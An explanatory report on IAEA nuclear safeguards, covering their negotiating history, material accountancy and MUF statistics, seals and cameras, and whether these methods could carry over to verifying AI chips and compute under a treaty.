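# Material accountancy, seals and cameras in IAEA safeguards, and what they offer for verifying AI chips and compute

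## What do IAEA safeguards check, and why compare them with AI chips?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957, that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards are the technical measures it uses to check this: audits of records, measurements, seals, cameras, sensors and visits by inspectors. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* lists only about 270 inspectors, and a verification budget of about 148 million euros for 2020.

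Safeguards make it more likely that other states will find out early if a state takes its own nuclear material. Fear of being found out is supposed to deter the state, since safeguards do not physically stop it. The IAEA (2022) states in its *Safeguards Glossary* that it aims to provide credible rather than absolute assurance.

### Why plutonium and enriched uranium

A nuclear explosive needs a material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, in practice either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Both are hard to get. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and a state needs an enrichment plant to raise that share. The IAEA classes enriched uranium as high enriched if it contains 20% uranium-235 or more, and as low enriched if it contains less. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors produce it when uranium-238, the common isotope, captures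 neutrons, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel.

The IAEA calls a material "direct use" if it can go into an explosive without further enrichment or more time in a reactor. This category covers plutonium, high enriched uranium and uranium-233, which reactors can make from thorium. It includes plutonium in spent fuel, although extracting it takes longer. Natural, depleted and low enriched uranium, including the fuel of most power reactors, are "indirect use".

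Outsiders can look for the plants that enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, because a team cannot do either in an ordinary office, as it could with work on a bomb design.

### What a state has to declare

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. Each state's comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA covers all uranium, thorium and plutonium in all peaceful nuclear activities on its territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere.

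The state sets up a national accounting system and sends the IAEA an initial report on its whole inventory. It then reports imports, exports and other changes, supplies design information on its nuclear facilities, and lets inspectors in. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for the design of a new plant as soon as the state decides to build it; the older rule required only preliminary information, 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The rules deliberately exclude some material. Full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel, so it does not cover mines. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use that its agreement does not forbid, such as submarine propulsion, after making an arrangement with the agency.

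Inspectors have to establish that a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it declared is accurate, and complete, meaning that it declared everything. Completeness is much harder to establish, because a state's records don't show what it left out of them. The Additional Protocol, an agreement based on a model that the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1997, helps by giving the agency access to more places and more information, such as details of uranium mines and the manufacture of certain nuclear equipment. For 2024, Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, and for these the IAEA drew a conclusion only about declared material.

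Two other kinds of agreement exist, and neither covers the whole country. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and have item-specific agreements, under which the IAEA safeguards only the material, equipment or plants named in the agreement. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear-armed (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have voluntary offer agreements. Each state offers a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA picks from it.

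### How much material, and how soon

Under a comprehensive agreement, the formal aim of safeguards is to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in a timely manner, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Most of these terms have technical meanings.

Diversion is the removal of declared material from its declared use. For these agreements, the IAEA defines it as removal from peaceful activities for use in nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". The last phrase means that inspectors do not have to prove what missing material was for.

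A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is more than the finished device contains, because some material is unavoidably lost in processing and manufacture.

What counts as "timely" depends on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon component, which the IAEA calls the conversion time. The quantities and conversion times in the table below come from the IAEA's glossary. The figures for the timeliness goals, which set how quickly the agency wants to detect a sudden diversion, come from the US Department of Energy.

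| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or another compound | 1 month |
| High enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or another compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
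| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | 12 months |

The 75 kg figure in the bottom row is less lenient than it looks, because at 5% enrichment that much uranium-235 comes in 1.5 tonnes of uranium, all of which would still need further enrichment.

The top rows are worrying because a state that already held separated plutonium as metal could shape it into components in 7 to 10 days, well within the one-month timeliness goal. The conversion times are close to the worst case, since they leave out transport and final assembly and assume the state has already built and tested everything else. Even so, meeting the timeliness goal does not guarantee a warning before the components exist.

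The IAEA (2025) still uses these goals, and reminded Iran of the one for high enriched uranium in a letter of 30 July 2025. The agency has relaxed the goals for states where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For example, if it is confident that a country has no hidden reprocessing plant, it can visit that country's spent fuel less often.

### Accounting for material and watching it

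Material accountancy means recording, measuring and independently verifying how much nuclear material is present in an area and how much enters and leaves it. A plant's operator measures the material and keeps records, the state compiles reports from those records, and the IAEA checks the records and reports against the material. All three work in units called material balance areas, whose boundaries are chosen so that inflows, outflows and stock can be measured and a balance calculated. The operator periodically takes a physical inventory, and the difference between the stock expected from the records and the stock found is called material unaccounted for (MUF).

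The significance of a non-zero MUF depends on the type of facility. Most reactors are item facilities, where the material stays in countable units that nobody opens. MUF there should be zero, and any other value indicates a problem, even if it is only a clerical error. In a bulk facility, such as a reprocessing plant, the material is processed as powder, liquid or gas. Operators have to weigh, sample and analyse it, and every measurement has some error, so the books almost never balance exactly.

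Containment and surveillance (C/S) covers the time between measurements. Containment is a physical barrier, such as a vessel lid or a storage container, usually with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. Surveillance is observation by inspectors or, more often, by cameras and other recording devices. Together they give the IAEA continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence that nobody has changed, swapped or moved an item or stock since inspectors last verified it. Inspectors then do not need to measure everything again at each visit.

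### One fuel assembly, from delivery to pond

Light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, use low enriched uranium oxide fuel, pressed into pellets and sealed in metal rods. A bundle of these rods, called a fuel assembly, stays in one piece from the factory to the spent-fuel pond.

The uranium is measured at the fuel fabrication plant, which is a bulk facility. When an assembly leaves, the fabricator records a shipment, and the reactor operator records a receipt. The operator does not have to measure the uranium again, and the IAEA's reporting rules include a code, "labelled", for figures carried over from measurements at another site. The agency matches reported shipments with reported receipts at its headquarters, so an assembly that left the plant and never arrived would appear as an unmatched entry.

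In the fresh-fuel store, inspectors count the assemblies and test some of them with radiation detectors, without opening them. They are looking for gross defects, which are items missing all or most of their declared material, such as dummies. How many they test depends on the detection probability they want, which is the chance that verification reveals a diversion of a stated size. A fresh-fuel check might aim for 50%. If four of a store's 60 assemblies were dummies, testing ten at random would find at least one dummy about 53% of the time, assuming the test is always accurate.

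During refuelling, the operator lifts the assembly into the core and logs its position. Inspectors verify the fuel in the open core by sight and with instruments, then seal the reactor once the operator has closed it. Many reactors now run for around 18 months between refuellings. If an annual inspection falls while the reactor is running, inspectors rely on the intact seal and the operator's list of the fuel loaded.

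As a fuel assembly sits in the running reactor core, its uranium-235 burns up and plutonium builds up. Nobody can weigh either while the reactor runs, so the operator calculates both from the thermal power produced and records them in the books as "nuclear loss" and "nuclear production". The assembly looks much the same when it comes out and keeps its identity in the records. However, its timeliness goal drops from 12 months, the goal for the indirect-use material that went in, to three months, because it now contains plutonium.

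After discharge, the assembly goes into the spent-fuel pond, where the water cools it and shields people from its radiation. The operator logs the new position. IAEA cameras typically film the pond so that inspectors can check whether anything large enough to hold fuel has left it. Inspectors visit to review the recordings, count the assemblies and look at them from above through a device that picks up Cerenkov light, the blue glow that irradiated fuel produces in water. The glow lets them distinguish spent fuel from objects that are not fuel. Finding a single missing rod requires a more precise instrument, a tomographic scanner that measures the gamma rays from an assembly.

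No single party follows the fuel assembly all the way from fabrication to the storage pond. The fabricator measured the uranium, the operator tracked the assembly and calculated what the reactor did to it, and the IAEA tested samples, sealed the core and filmed the pond. The agency's confidence comes from how well these records agree. This assembly is about the easiest case to verify because its outward form never changes.

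### Why AI researchers look to this system

Researchers who work on AI governance, the rules and institutions for controlling AI, also face a verification problem. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) treats verification as a central piece of AI governance and assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools, one at a time, for use on AI. The comparison is appealing largely because training a large AI model requires so much hardware. A developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model to adjust billions of numerical settings, which takes thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips, working together in data centres for weeks or months. A warehouse of chips cannot cross a border unseen, as software can. The computing work the chips do, called compute, can be measured in arithmetic operations or in chip-hours. One chip-hour is one chip available or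 running for one hour, so 10,000 chips running for 30 days come to 7.2 million chip-hours.

Suppose states agreed by treaty to limit the training of large models. Each would want to know where the others' chips are and what those chips are doing. Keeping track of chips looks a lot like keeping track of fuel assemblies, since a chip is also a countable unit that someone makes, ships and installs. Checking what a chip is doing has no such obvious counterpart, because the same chip can serve an ordinary chatbot in the morning and a forbidden training run in the afternoon without being moved, and the finished computation leaves no material to weigh. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" tend to treat two questions as one, whether such an agency should exist and whether its methods would work. The second can be examined without settling the first, by asking whether accountancy, seals and cameras would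 each still work if inspectors had to account for chips or hours of chip use.

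## How did bookkeeping, seals and cameras come to be combined?

Safeguards began in the 1950s as a condition of sale. The United States, and soon other suppliers, exported nuclear materials and equipment under agreements that let them check that the buyer used the goods only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA (1983) calls these the first agreements between states to include arrangements for checking compliance. The agency began taking over the checks in the early 1960s. Accountancy was their basis from the start. Seals and cameras gained a formal role alongside it only in 1971, after a negotiation in which industrial states tried to limit what inspectors could see and do.

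### Single reactors and shipments

The IAEA's Board of Governors rejected the agency's first attempt at a safeguards agreement. Japan had asked the agency for three tonnes of uranium, and in January 1959 the staff sent the Board a draft that provided for design drawings, reports and inspections. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001), a study based largely on the agency's meeting records, reports that Board members disliked giving the agency broad discretion and wanted to see a complete system with clear limits first. South Africa doubted that so little uranium justified safeguards, and India thought a simple pledge from Japan would be enough.

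The system that the IAEA's Board adopted in January 1961 was modest. Published as Information Circular 26 (INFCIRC/26), it covered only reactors of up to 100 thermal megawatts. Inspectors could audit reports, check the material physically, take samples and measurements, and examine instruments. States reported twice a year, and even large plants received at most six routine inspections a year. The first inspection took place in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

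INFCIRC/26 also did not cover whatever a state later produced with plutonium from a safeguarded reactor, though it covered the plutonium itself. An extension in 1964 closed this gap and added larger reactors. In 1965 the Board replaced the system with INFCIRC/66, which it extended to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel fabrication in 1968.

INFCIRC/66 still covered only particular items, and it remains the basis of today's item-specific agreements. But other material also became subject to safeguards if a state produced or processed it in a safeguarded plant or with safeguarded material. Bytchkov and Carlson call this principle "contamination" in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*. It made the bookkeeping awkward because, as Ozga notes, the agency had to apply complex formulas when safeguarded and unsafeguarded material went through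 the same plant.

### One set of books for a whole country

The Non-Proliferation Treaty changed the task of safeguards. *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006) says the biggest question US and Soviet negotiators had left unresolved by 1966 was how to verify the promise not to make nuclear weapons. They eventually agreed that the IAEA would safeguard all the peaceful nuclear material of every member state without nuclear weapons. The *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970), Australia's confidential instructions to its diplomats, describes this job as "quite different" from the original concept of safeguards, and adds that some countries disagreed.

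The Board set up the Safeguards Committee in April 1970 to work out what the new agreements should contain. Nearly 50 states took part in its 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971, and the Board approved the result in April 1971 as INFCIRC/153, the model for today's comprehensive agreements. Because the new agreements would cover the whole country, each state would have a single inventory regardless of where the material came from, as the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971) explains. The formulas for mixed material were therefore no longer needed.

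Most of the states that had already ratified the treaty had to conclude their agreements by the end of February 1972. Ozga reports that the committee therefore had to discuss the new approach before technical experts had finished working out its principles and procedures.

### What the industrial states wanted

Countries such as West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons, feared that safeguards would hold back their industries while leaving those of the nuclear-armed states alone. West Germany's representative in Vienna recalled this fear in a collection of accounts by five negotiators (Ungerer, 1971, in *Safeguards*). These countries also feared that inspectors might learn commercial secrets about manufacturing processes, and members of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, worried about espionage from the Eastern bloc as well. The United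 States and Britain offered to open their own civil plants to the IAEA, which eased the complaint about unequal treatment but did not remove it.

Since 1967, West Germany had been promoting a remedy in which safeguards would track the flow of nuclear material mechanically at "strategic points". Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, writing in the same collection as Ungerer, described these as locations where material is easiest to measure, contain or observe. Inspectors would normally visit only those parts of the plant. The United States and Canada saw early that the approach implicitly restricted inspectors' authority and access. The Soviet Union rejected it until West Germany convinced Moscow that German membership of the treaty depended on the approach. The treaty's preamble endorses it, although Ozga observes that nobody had proved at the time that it worked.

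Material balance areas suited this plan because inspectors who can measure everything that enters and leaves an area have much less need to know what happens inside it. The committee allowed a state to ask for a separate balance area around any process step that involved commercially sensitive information. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, another of the five negotiators, thought safeguards should not resemble "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder". He wanted the fuel cycle divided into blocks so that companies could work undisturbed within each one.

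The industrial states also wanted the IAEA to rely on national accounting systems. Euratom already inspected its members' plants and did not want a second inspectorate repeating the work. Japan, which belonged to no such group, wanted equal treatment. The agency also could not have afforded to run the accounts of every plant itself. The committee made each state responsible for its own system and had the IAEA verify the findings. But Kratzer stressed that a judgement of no diversion must rest on objective evidence, not on the inspected party's word. The agency therefore kept the right to make independent measurements.

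The IAEA had still not settled how much credit to give a state for a good national system. Its *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from the mid-1970s, reports that the Board had agreed to a larger detection threshold for states that continuously verified their operators' accounts themselves. It acknowledges that nobody had quantified how stricter national checks would improve the agency's own conclusions.

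Cost was a concern throughout the negotiations. Delegations disagreed over whether the IAEA, the inspected states or the nuclear-armed states should pay. They agreed to fund safeguards from the agency's regular budget and limit what poorer members would contribute. Depending on the type of plant and the material in it, they also capped routine inspection time, measured in days or years of one inspector's work. A small research reactor might get one inspection a year, while a commercial reprocessing plant might get several inspector-years, enough for continuous access.

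Several proposals would have limited the agency further. The table compares some of them, as Ozga reports them, with what the committee adopted.

| Proposal | Outcome in INFCIRC/153 |
|---|---|
| Japan: the IAEA should observe seals and instruments that the state had installed, and not install its own | The IAEA may install its own equipment, after making arrangements with the state |
| Japan: no unannounced inspections | The IAEA may carry out part of its routine inspections unannounced |
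| West Germany: access only to strategic points, unless the state reports abnormal losses and the agency justifies going further | Routine inspections keep to strategic points and records; special inspections can go further, with the state's agreement |
| Japan: inspection frequency should depend on how effective the national system is | Effectiveness counts as one factor among several |

The first row matters most for seals and cameras, because if the committee had accepted Japan's proposal, the agency's evidence about what happened between inspections would have come from devices owned by the inspected state.

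### Why accountancy came first

Paragraph 29 of INFCIRC/153 makes material accountancy a measure of "fundamental importance" and describes containment and surveillance (C/S) as "important complementary measures". Part of the reason for this ranking was technical, and specialists had accepted it well before 1970. Nuclear material is unusually easy to detect and measure accurately, which the IAEA notes is not true of conventional explosives, poison gases or bacteria. It was also scarce and expensive, and plant operators already kept records of it for economic and safety reasons. Sweden had endorsed accounting as the principal tool of control during the talks on INFCIRC/66.

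Containment and surveillance (C/S) could hardly have come before material accountancy, because a seal shows that a container stayed shut, but someone must already have measured what is inside. *Containment and surveillance in international safeguards*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, also recounts that inspectors had little equipment for almost a decade after 1957, and that the film cameras and seals that became the "backbone of C/S" arrived at about the time of INFCIRC/153.

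An earlier draft shows the politics more clearly. Bytchkov and Carlson draw on a history of the negotiations that a consultancy wrote for the US government in 1984. According to that history, the committee first considered a narrower technical objective, measuring material unaccounted for. It replaced this with the timely detection of diversion, because procedures other than accounting could also achieve that. The compromise in paragraph 29 was therefore more favourable to C/S than the starting point had been.

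Accountancy kept an advantage because the agency was to express its results as quantities, which cameras can help support but cannot produce. The IAEA Bulletin describes the technical aim as stating how much material is unaccounted for in a given part of a plant over a given time, and how precise that figure is.

Ozga links the ranking to cost. Negotiators wrote into the text the methods they considered cost-effective: accountancy complemented by containment and surveillance, statistical sampling, and a focus on the material closest to weapons use. Technical advice probably did not support all of these choices. In 1969 the IAEA's own consultants had reported that confidence depended much more on a plant's characteristics and how the agency deployed its inspections than on the number of measurements. The committee nevertheless turned down a draft that would have let the agency reject a plant's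 design. Jiri Beranek, a Czech safeguards adviser, later told Ozga that strategic points had made safeguards more expensive and complicated.

On this evidence, putting accountancy first was mainly a technical judgement, while the limits on where inspectors could go and for how long were mainly a political bargain. The two motives are hard to separate completely, because accountancy was also the measure industrial states found easiest to accept. It produced numbers that looked objective, used records companies already kept, and let inspectors stay at the edges of a process. Ozga does not trace the decision to put accountancy first to any one delegation, so the mix of motives remains uncertain.

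The bargain left inspectors poorly equipped to check whether a state had declared all its nuclear material, though few delegations worried about this at the time. The committee dismissed the idea that the agency might use all available information about where a state's material was. Australia warned that a hostile neighbour could supply false reports and set off something like a police investigation. Italy could not conceive of the agency having to concern itself with material that a state had left off its inventory. The agency faced that situation in 1991, when Iraq's secret programme was discovered.

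### The case for giving seals and cameras more weight

By the late 1970s the ranking was becoming harder to justify, because accountancy was growing more difficult in the plants that mattered most. Several more countries had arranged to buy reprocessing or enrichment technology, and in such bulk plants a small percentage error can amount to enough material for a weapon. By 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission had cut unaccounted-for material in its production plants to below 1% a year. But 1% of a tonne of plutonium is 10 kg, more than the significant quantity of 8 kg.

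The IAEA had already described the difficulty in its mid-1970s article. A national system could not reliably detect a loss smaller than about twice the expected measurement error. If that amount was too large compared with what a bomb needs, the only solutions at the time were to take inventories more often or divide the plant into smaller balance areas, both of which meant more inspection work and higher costs.

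C/S could avoid this problem because the evidence from an intact seal does not become less precise as the amount of material behind it grows. Cameras also record between inventories, so they can give earlier warning than an annual material balance, without stopping production. Those who wanted C/S to count for more saw these as reasons to let it support part of the conclusion on its own, at least in large bulk plants and in stores where material sits untouched for long periods.

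The main objection to relying on C/S is that it doesn't measure quantity. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors know that something may have happened, but they have to measure again to find out how much material is missing. The chance that a camera would catch a diversion is also hard to quantify, since it depends on which route the diverter chooses and whether anyone thought to cover it. With accountancy, the agency can at least estimate the measurement errors. These objections seem strong enough to justify keeping accountancy as the foundation, but they count less against relying heavily on C/S for items that inspectors have already measured and sealed.

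### From film to remote data

The caps on inspection time gave the agency a practical reason to use more devices, whatever their formal status. Kratzer had expected this in 1971, and named seals and tamper-proof instruments as ways to reduce the need for in-person inspections.

The early metal seals were small caps that closed over the ends of a wire. With them, inspectors no longer had to remeasure a container's contents at every visit. However, an inspector had to cut the seal off and send it to Vienna, where staff compared marks inside the cap with a record made before its use, so the result came only after the visit. Film cameras took single frames at intervals of several minutes, so nobody had to stay at a pond or a store to watch it. But inspectors had to collect and replace the film, and someone had to develop it and look through thousands of nearly identical pictures.

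As the number of devices grew, the IAEA began to combine them more deliberately. In "dual C/S", it covers the same material with two independent devices, such as a seal and a camera, that are unlikely to fail in the same way. If one fails, inspectors can often rely on the other and avoid a full remeasurement. James Larrimore, who helped write the detailed inspection rules that the agency introduced in 1991, reports good early experience with this approach in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*.

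Video removed the need to develop film. Digital cameras, which the agency adopted widely from the late 1990s, also let software pick out the frames in which something moved, so reviewers no longer have to give every image the same attention. Electronic seals record the time of each opening and closing. An inspector can read that record on the spot, without sending the seal to Vienna, and does not have to be present each time an operator has a legitimate reason to open a container.

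With remote transmission, cameras and seals send their data to the agency, so inspectors can make fewer trips just to collect recordings, and staff can notice a failed camera within days instead of at the next visit. Even with this equipment, inspectors still have to go to the plant and take measurements to verify the physical inventory.

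## How does material accountancy detect a loss, and how small a loss?

A physical inventory is one step in a cycle much like a shop's annual stocktake. A shopkeeper adds deliveries to the opening stock, subtracts sales, and checks the result against what is on the shelves. A plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder makes the same comparison but measures its material instead of counting it, so measurement errors limit how small a loss it can detect. At the largest plants, an annual balance can reliably detect a loss only if it is about 30 significant quantities of plutonium or more.

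### From the balance area to the closed books

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. The IAEA uses the plant's design information to divide it into material balance areas. The IAEA guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019) gives an example with four areas, one each for receiving and dissolving the fuel, the main chemical process, waste, and the finished product. Smaller areas make a discrepancy easier to locate, but someone has to measure everything that crosses each extra boundary. The agency also chooses key measurement points, such as a tank that staff can sample, where the material is in a form they can measure.

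The operator then records every batch that enters or leaves an area, in grams of plutonium. The records include the weights, tank readings and laboratory results, so inspectors can check how the operator arrived at each figure. If a drum leaves one area with a declared content of 100 kg and the next area measures 95 kg, the operator records a shipper/receiver difference of 5 kg. These differences matter a great deal at a reprocessing plant, because the plutonium content of arriving fuel is known only from the reactor operator's calculation until the plant dissolves the fuel and measures it.

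Usually once a year, the operator stops the process, moves as much material as possible into containers and tanks where staff can measure it, and lists everything present. At a large plant this physical inventory takes about a week, including the preparation, the cleaning of equipment and the checking of discrepancies, according to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, a critical assessment from the Union of Concerned Scientists. The operator can then close the balance:

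MUF = (opening stock + inflows − outflows) − closing stock

Suppose the plant started the year with 300 kg of plutonium, took in 8,000 kg and sent out 7,992 kg. According to the books, the closing stock should be 308 kg. If the operator finds 300 kg, MUF is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. If the operator finds more than 308 kg, MUF is negative. The operator, the state and the IAEA each test whether measurement error could explain the result.

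So far, every figure has come from the operator, who may be diverting material. So after checking the records, inspectors choose items at random and measure them with the agency's own instruments or send samples to its laboratories.

Inspectors need their own measurements because MUF reveals only some diversions. If an operator takes 8 kg and truthfully reports the smaller stock, the loss appears in MUF, and the operator has to hope that it passes for measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". If the operator takes 8 kg but still lists it as present, the loss doesn't appear in MUF. Some containers then hold less than the records state, and only an independent measurement can show it. The IAEA calls this "diversion into D", after the statistic inspectors use to look for it.

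To calculate D for a group of similar items, inspectors take the average difference between the operator's figures and their own, and multiply it by the number of items in the group. If they measure ten of a store's 200 cans and find an average of 0.05 kg less per can than declared, D is 10 kg. They also recalculate MUF from their own measurements, which can reveal a diversion that combines both methods.

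An operator could also record too much plutonium as waste, which lowers the predicted stock until MUF looks normal. Inspectors may struggle to disprove such an entry, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 25% in the balance of a separate waste store, compared with 1% for plutonium in a reprocessing plant.

### Why measurement errors add up

Whether a MUF of 8 kg suggests a real loss depends on its standard error, which is the typical size of the combined measurement error in the balance. Statisticians calculate it by combining the errors in the opening stock, inflows, outflows and closing stock. They have to separate random errors, which vary between measurements and partly cancel out, from systematic errors, which push a whole series of measurements in the same direction, as a badly calibrated scale does.

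For n measurements of similar items, Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the variance of the total, which is the square of its standard error, as

nσ<sub>R</sub>² + n²σ<sub>S</sub>²

where σ<sub>R</sub> is the random error of one measurement and σ<sub>S</sub> is the systematic error that all n share.

Systematic error grows much faster than random error as the number of batches increases. Suppose the 8,000 kg arrives in 400 batches of 20 kg, and the random and systematic errors are each 1%, or 0.2 kg per batch. The random errors add up to only √400 × 0.2 = 4 kg, while the systematic errors add up to 400 × 0.2 = 80 kg. Measuring each batch several times would shrink the 4 kg but not the 80 kg. Operators can reduce systematic errors by measuring reference standards and correcting for the difference, but some unknown bias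 always remains.

### Why a detectable loss is 3.3 standard errors

MUF combines many measurements, so its errors follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) fairly closely. If nothing is missing, the curve is centred on zero, and 5% of results will be more than 1.65 standard errors above zero. Setting the alarm threshold there gives a 5% chance of a false alarm.

A real loss moves the whole curve up by the amount lost. A loss of 1.65 standard errors centres the curve on the threshold, so the test misses it half the time. To detect a loss 95% of the time, the centre of the curve has to be another 1.65 standard errors above the threshold, so that only 5% of results fall below it. The smallest loss the test can detect this reliably is therefore 1.65 + 1.65 = 3.3 standard errors.

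At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to 1%, the standard error is 80 kg, if errors in the stock are ignored. The alarm threshold is 132 kg and the detectable loss is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Lyman reports that in 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated a similar figure of 246 kg for the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was concerned that 200 to 300 kg a year could remain unaccounted for, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* on a proposed nuclear trade agreement with Japan.

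A loss smaller than 264 kg can still set off the alarm. A loss of 100 kg would do so about 35% of the time, but a loss of 8 kg would do so only about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% false-alarm rate. These figures also do not mean that 264 kg goes missing each year.

To detect a loss of 8 kg reliably, the plant would need a standard error of 8 / 3.3, or about 2.4 kg. That is 0.03% of the plutonium it processes in a year. Nuclear Engineering International puts the uncertainty of laboratory analysis, the most precise method inspectors have, at 0.1–1%. Bonner and colleagues show that even a much smaller plant, processing 100 significant quantities (800 kg of plutonium) a year, can fall short. If it measures them to 0.5%, its standard error is 4 kg.

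The 1% figure comes from standards that the IAEA established in the 1970s, based on what plants had achieved in normal operation. For several of these standards, the table shows the largest throughput at which a balance could still detect one significant quantity, using the 3.3 rule. The uranium rows assume low enriched uranium.

| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty of the balance | One significant quantity | Largest throughput per balance |
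|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | about 11,400 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | about 7,600 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 8 kg of plutonium | about 480 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 8 kg of plutonium | about 240 kg of plutonium |

Accountancy is therefore much weaker for plutonium than for low enriched uranium. The measurements are less accurate, and a much smaller amount matters.

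Inspectors could detect smaller losses by accepting more false alarms. Lyman argues that the 5% rate, which an IAEA advisory group set in the 1970s, is too cautious now that most people accept an occasional false alarm in exchange for strict airport security. However, a higher rate would not help much at a large plant. Accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm would only lower the detectable loss from 264 kg to about 199 kg, because the main obstacle is the 80 kg standard error. One in five balances would also trigger an investigation when nothing was missing, and inspectors and operators might start to treat alarms as routine.

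The IAEA once used a more lenient target, based on 3.29 standard errors, in place of one significant quantity. Lyman notes that the agency dropped this target from its criteria in 1991. The change did not affect what the measurements could detect, but Lyman suggests it may have hidden how poorly accountancy performs.

### What monthly balances improve

If operators close the balance more often, less material passes through the plant between balances, so each balance has smaller flow errors. Near-real-time accountancy is based on this idea. The operator keeps detailed stock and flow data, with the uncertainty of each measurement, and makes them available to the IAEA almost immediately. Large reprocessing plants typically close a balance every 10 to 30 days (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015, *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*).

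With monthly balances, the 8,000 kg plant would process about 667 kg per balance period. A 1% error on this is 6.7 kg, so the detectable loss falls from 264 kg to about 22 kg. Inspectors would also learn of the loss within weeks instead of up to a year later. Weekly balances would lower the detectable loss to about 5 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. Miller found that weekly inventories would be enough to detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity at a large plant.

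This calculation leaves out the errors in measuring the stock, which do not shrink when balances become more frequent. Suppose the plant holds about 300 kg in process and measures it with a 1% random error, or 3 kg, at the beginning and end of each period. The detectable loss then rises to about 26 kg for a monthly balance and 15 kg for a weekly one. Testing more often also makes a false alarm more likely over the year. To keep that chance at 5% for the whole year, the plant has to raise its monthly alarm threshold, which increases the detectable monthly loss by about another 30%.

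A large plant also cannot stop every week for a week-long inventory, so operators have to estimate the stock while the process is running. Sellinschegg, Ikawa and colleagues (1983), in *Near Real Time Material Accountancy*, explain that at most reprocessing plants the bulk of this stock sits in tanks between process steps, where operators can measure it. The plutonium in the solvent-extraction equipment, which does the chemical separation, did not seem directly measurable.

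Burr and colleagues describe how operators fill such gaps with engineering estimates and partial measurements. Instruments in a tank may record the liquid's level and density every few seconds, while staff measure its plutonium concentration much less often and infer it from the density between measurements. A diverter could exploit this by replacing plutonium solution with another liquid of the same density. If the swap took a day at a plant processing about 50 kg of plutonium daily, concentrations further along the process could be back to normal before the next monthly measurement.

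### Why slow losses are still hard to find

A diverter who knows about the monthly tests can remove 8 kg over a year by taking 0.67 kg a month, a tenth of the 6.7 kg monthly standard error. Adding the twelve balances together does not solve the problem. January's closing stock is February's opening stock, so the errors in these stock measurements cancel out in the total. But if the flow errors are systematic, they have the same sign every month, and the total has a standard error of 12 × 6.7 = 80 kg, the same as the annual balance.

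More frequent testing can make slow losses harder to detect. According to Bonner and colleagues, a mathematical analysis showed that annual balances detect a loss better than monthly ones at the same plant when the diverter spreads the loss in the way that best avoids detection. Some specialists in the 1980s had expected the opposite. Each monthly test compares only a small part of the loss with a raised threshold, while the annual test covers the whole loss.

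Statisticians responded with tests that carry evidence forward from one month to the next. In Page's test, the analyst divides each month's MUF by its standard error, subtracts a fixed allowance k and adds the result to a running score. If the score falls below zero, it restarts at zero:

new score = max(0, old score + MUF/σ − k)

A small k lets minor monthly shortfalls add up in the test, while a large k makes it respond mainly to sudden losses. Analysts can run the test with both values at once, each with its own alarm threshold.

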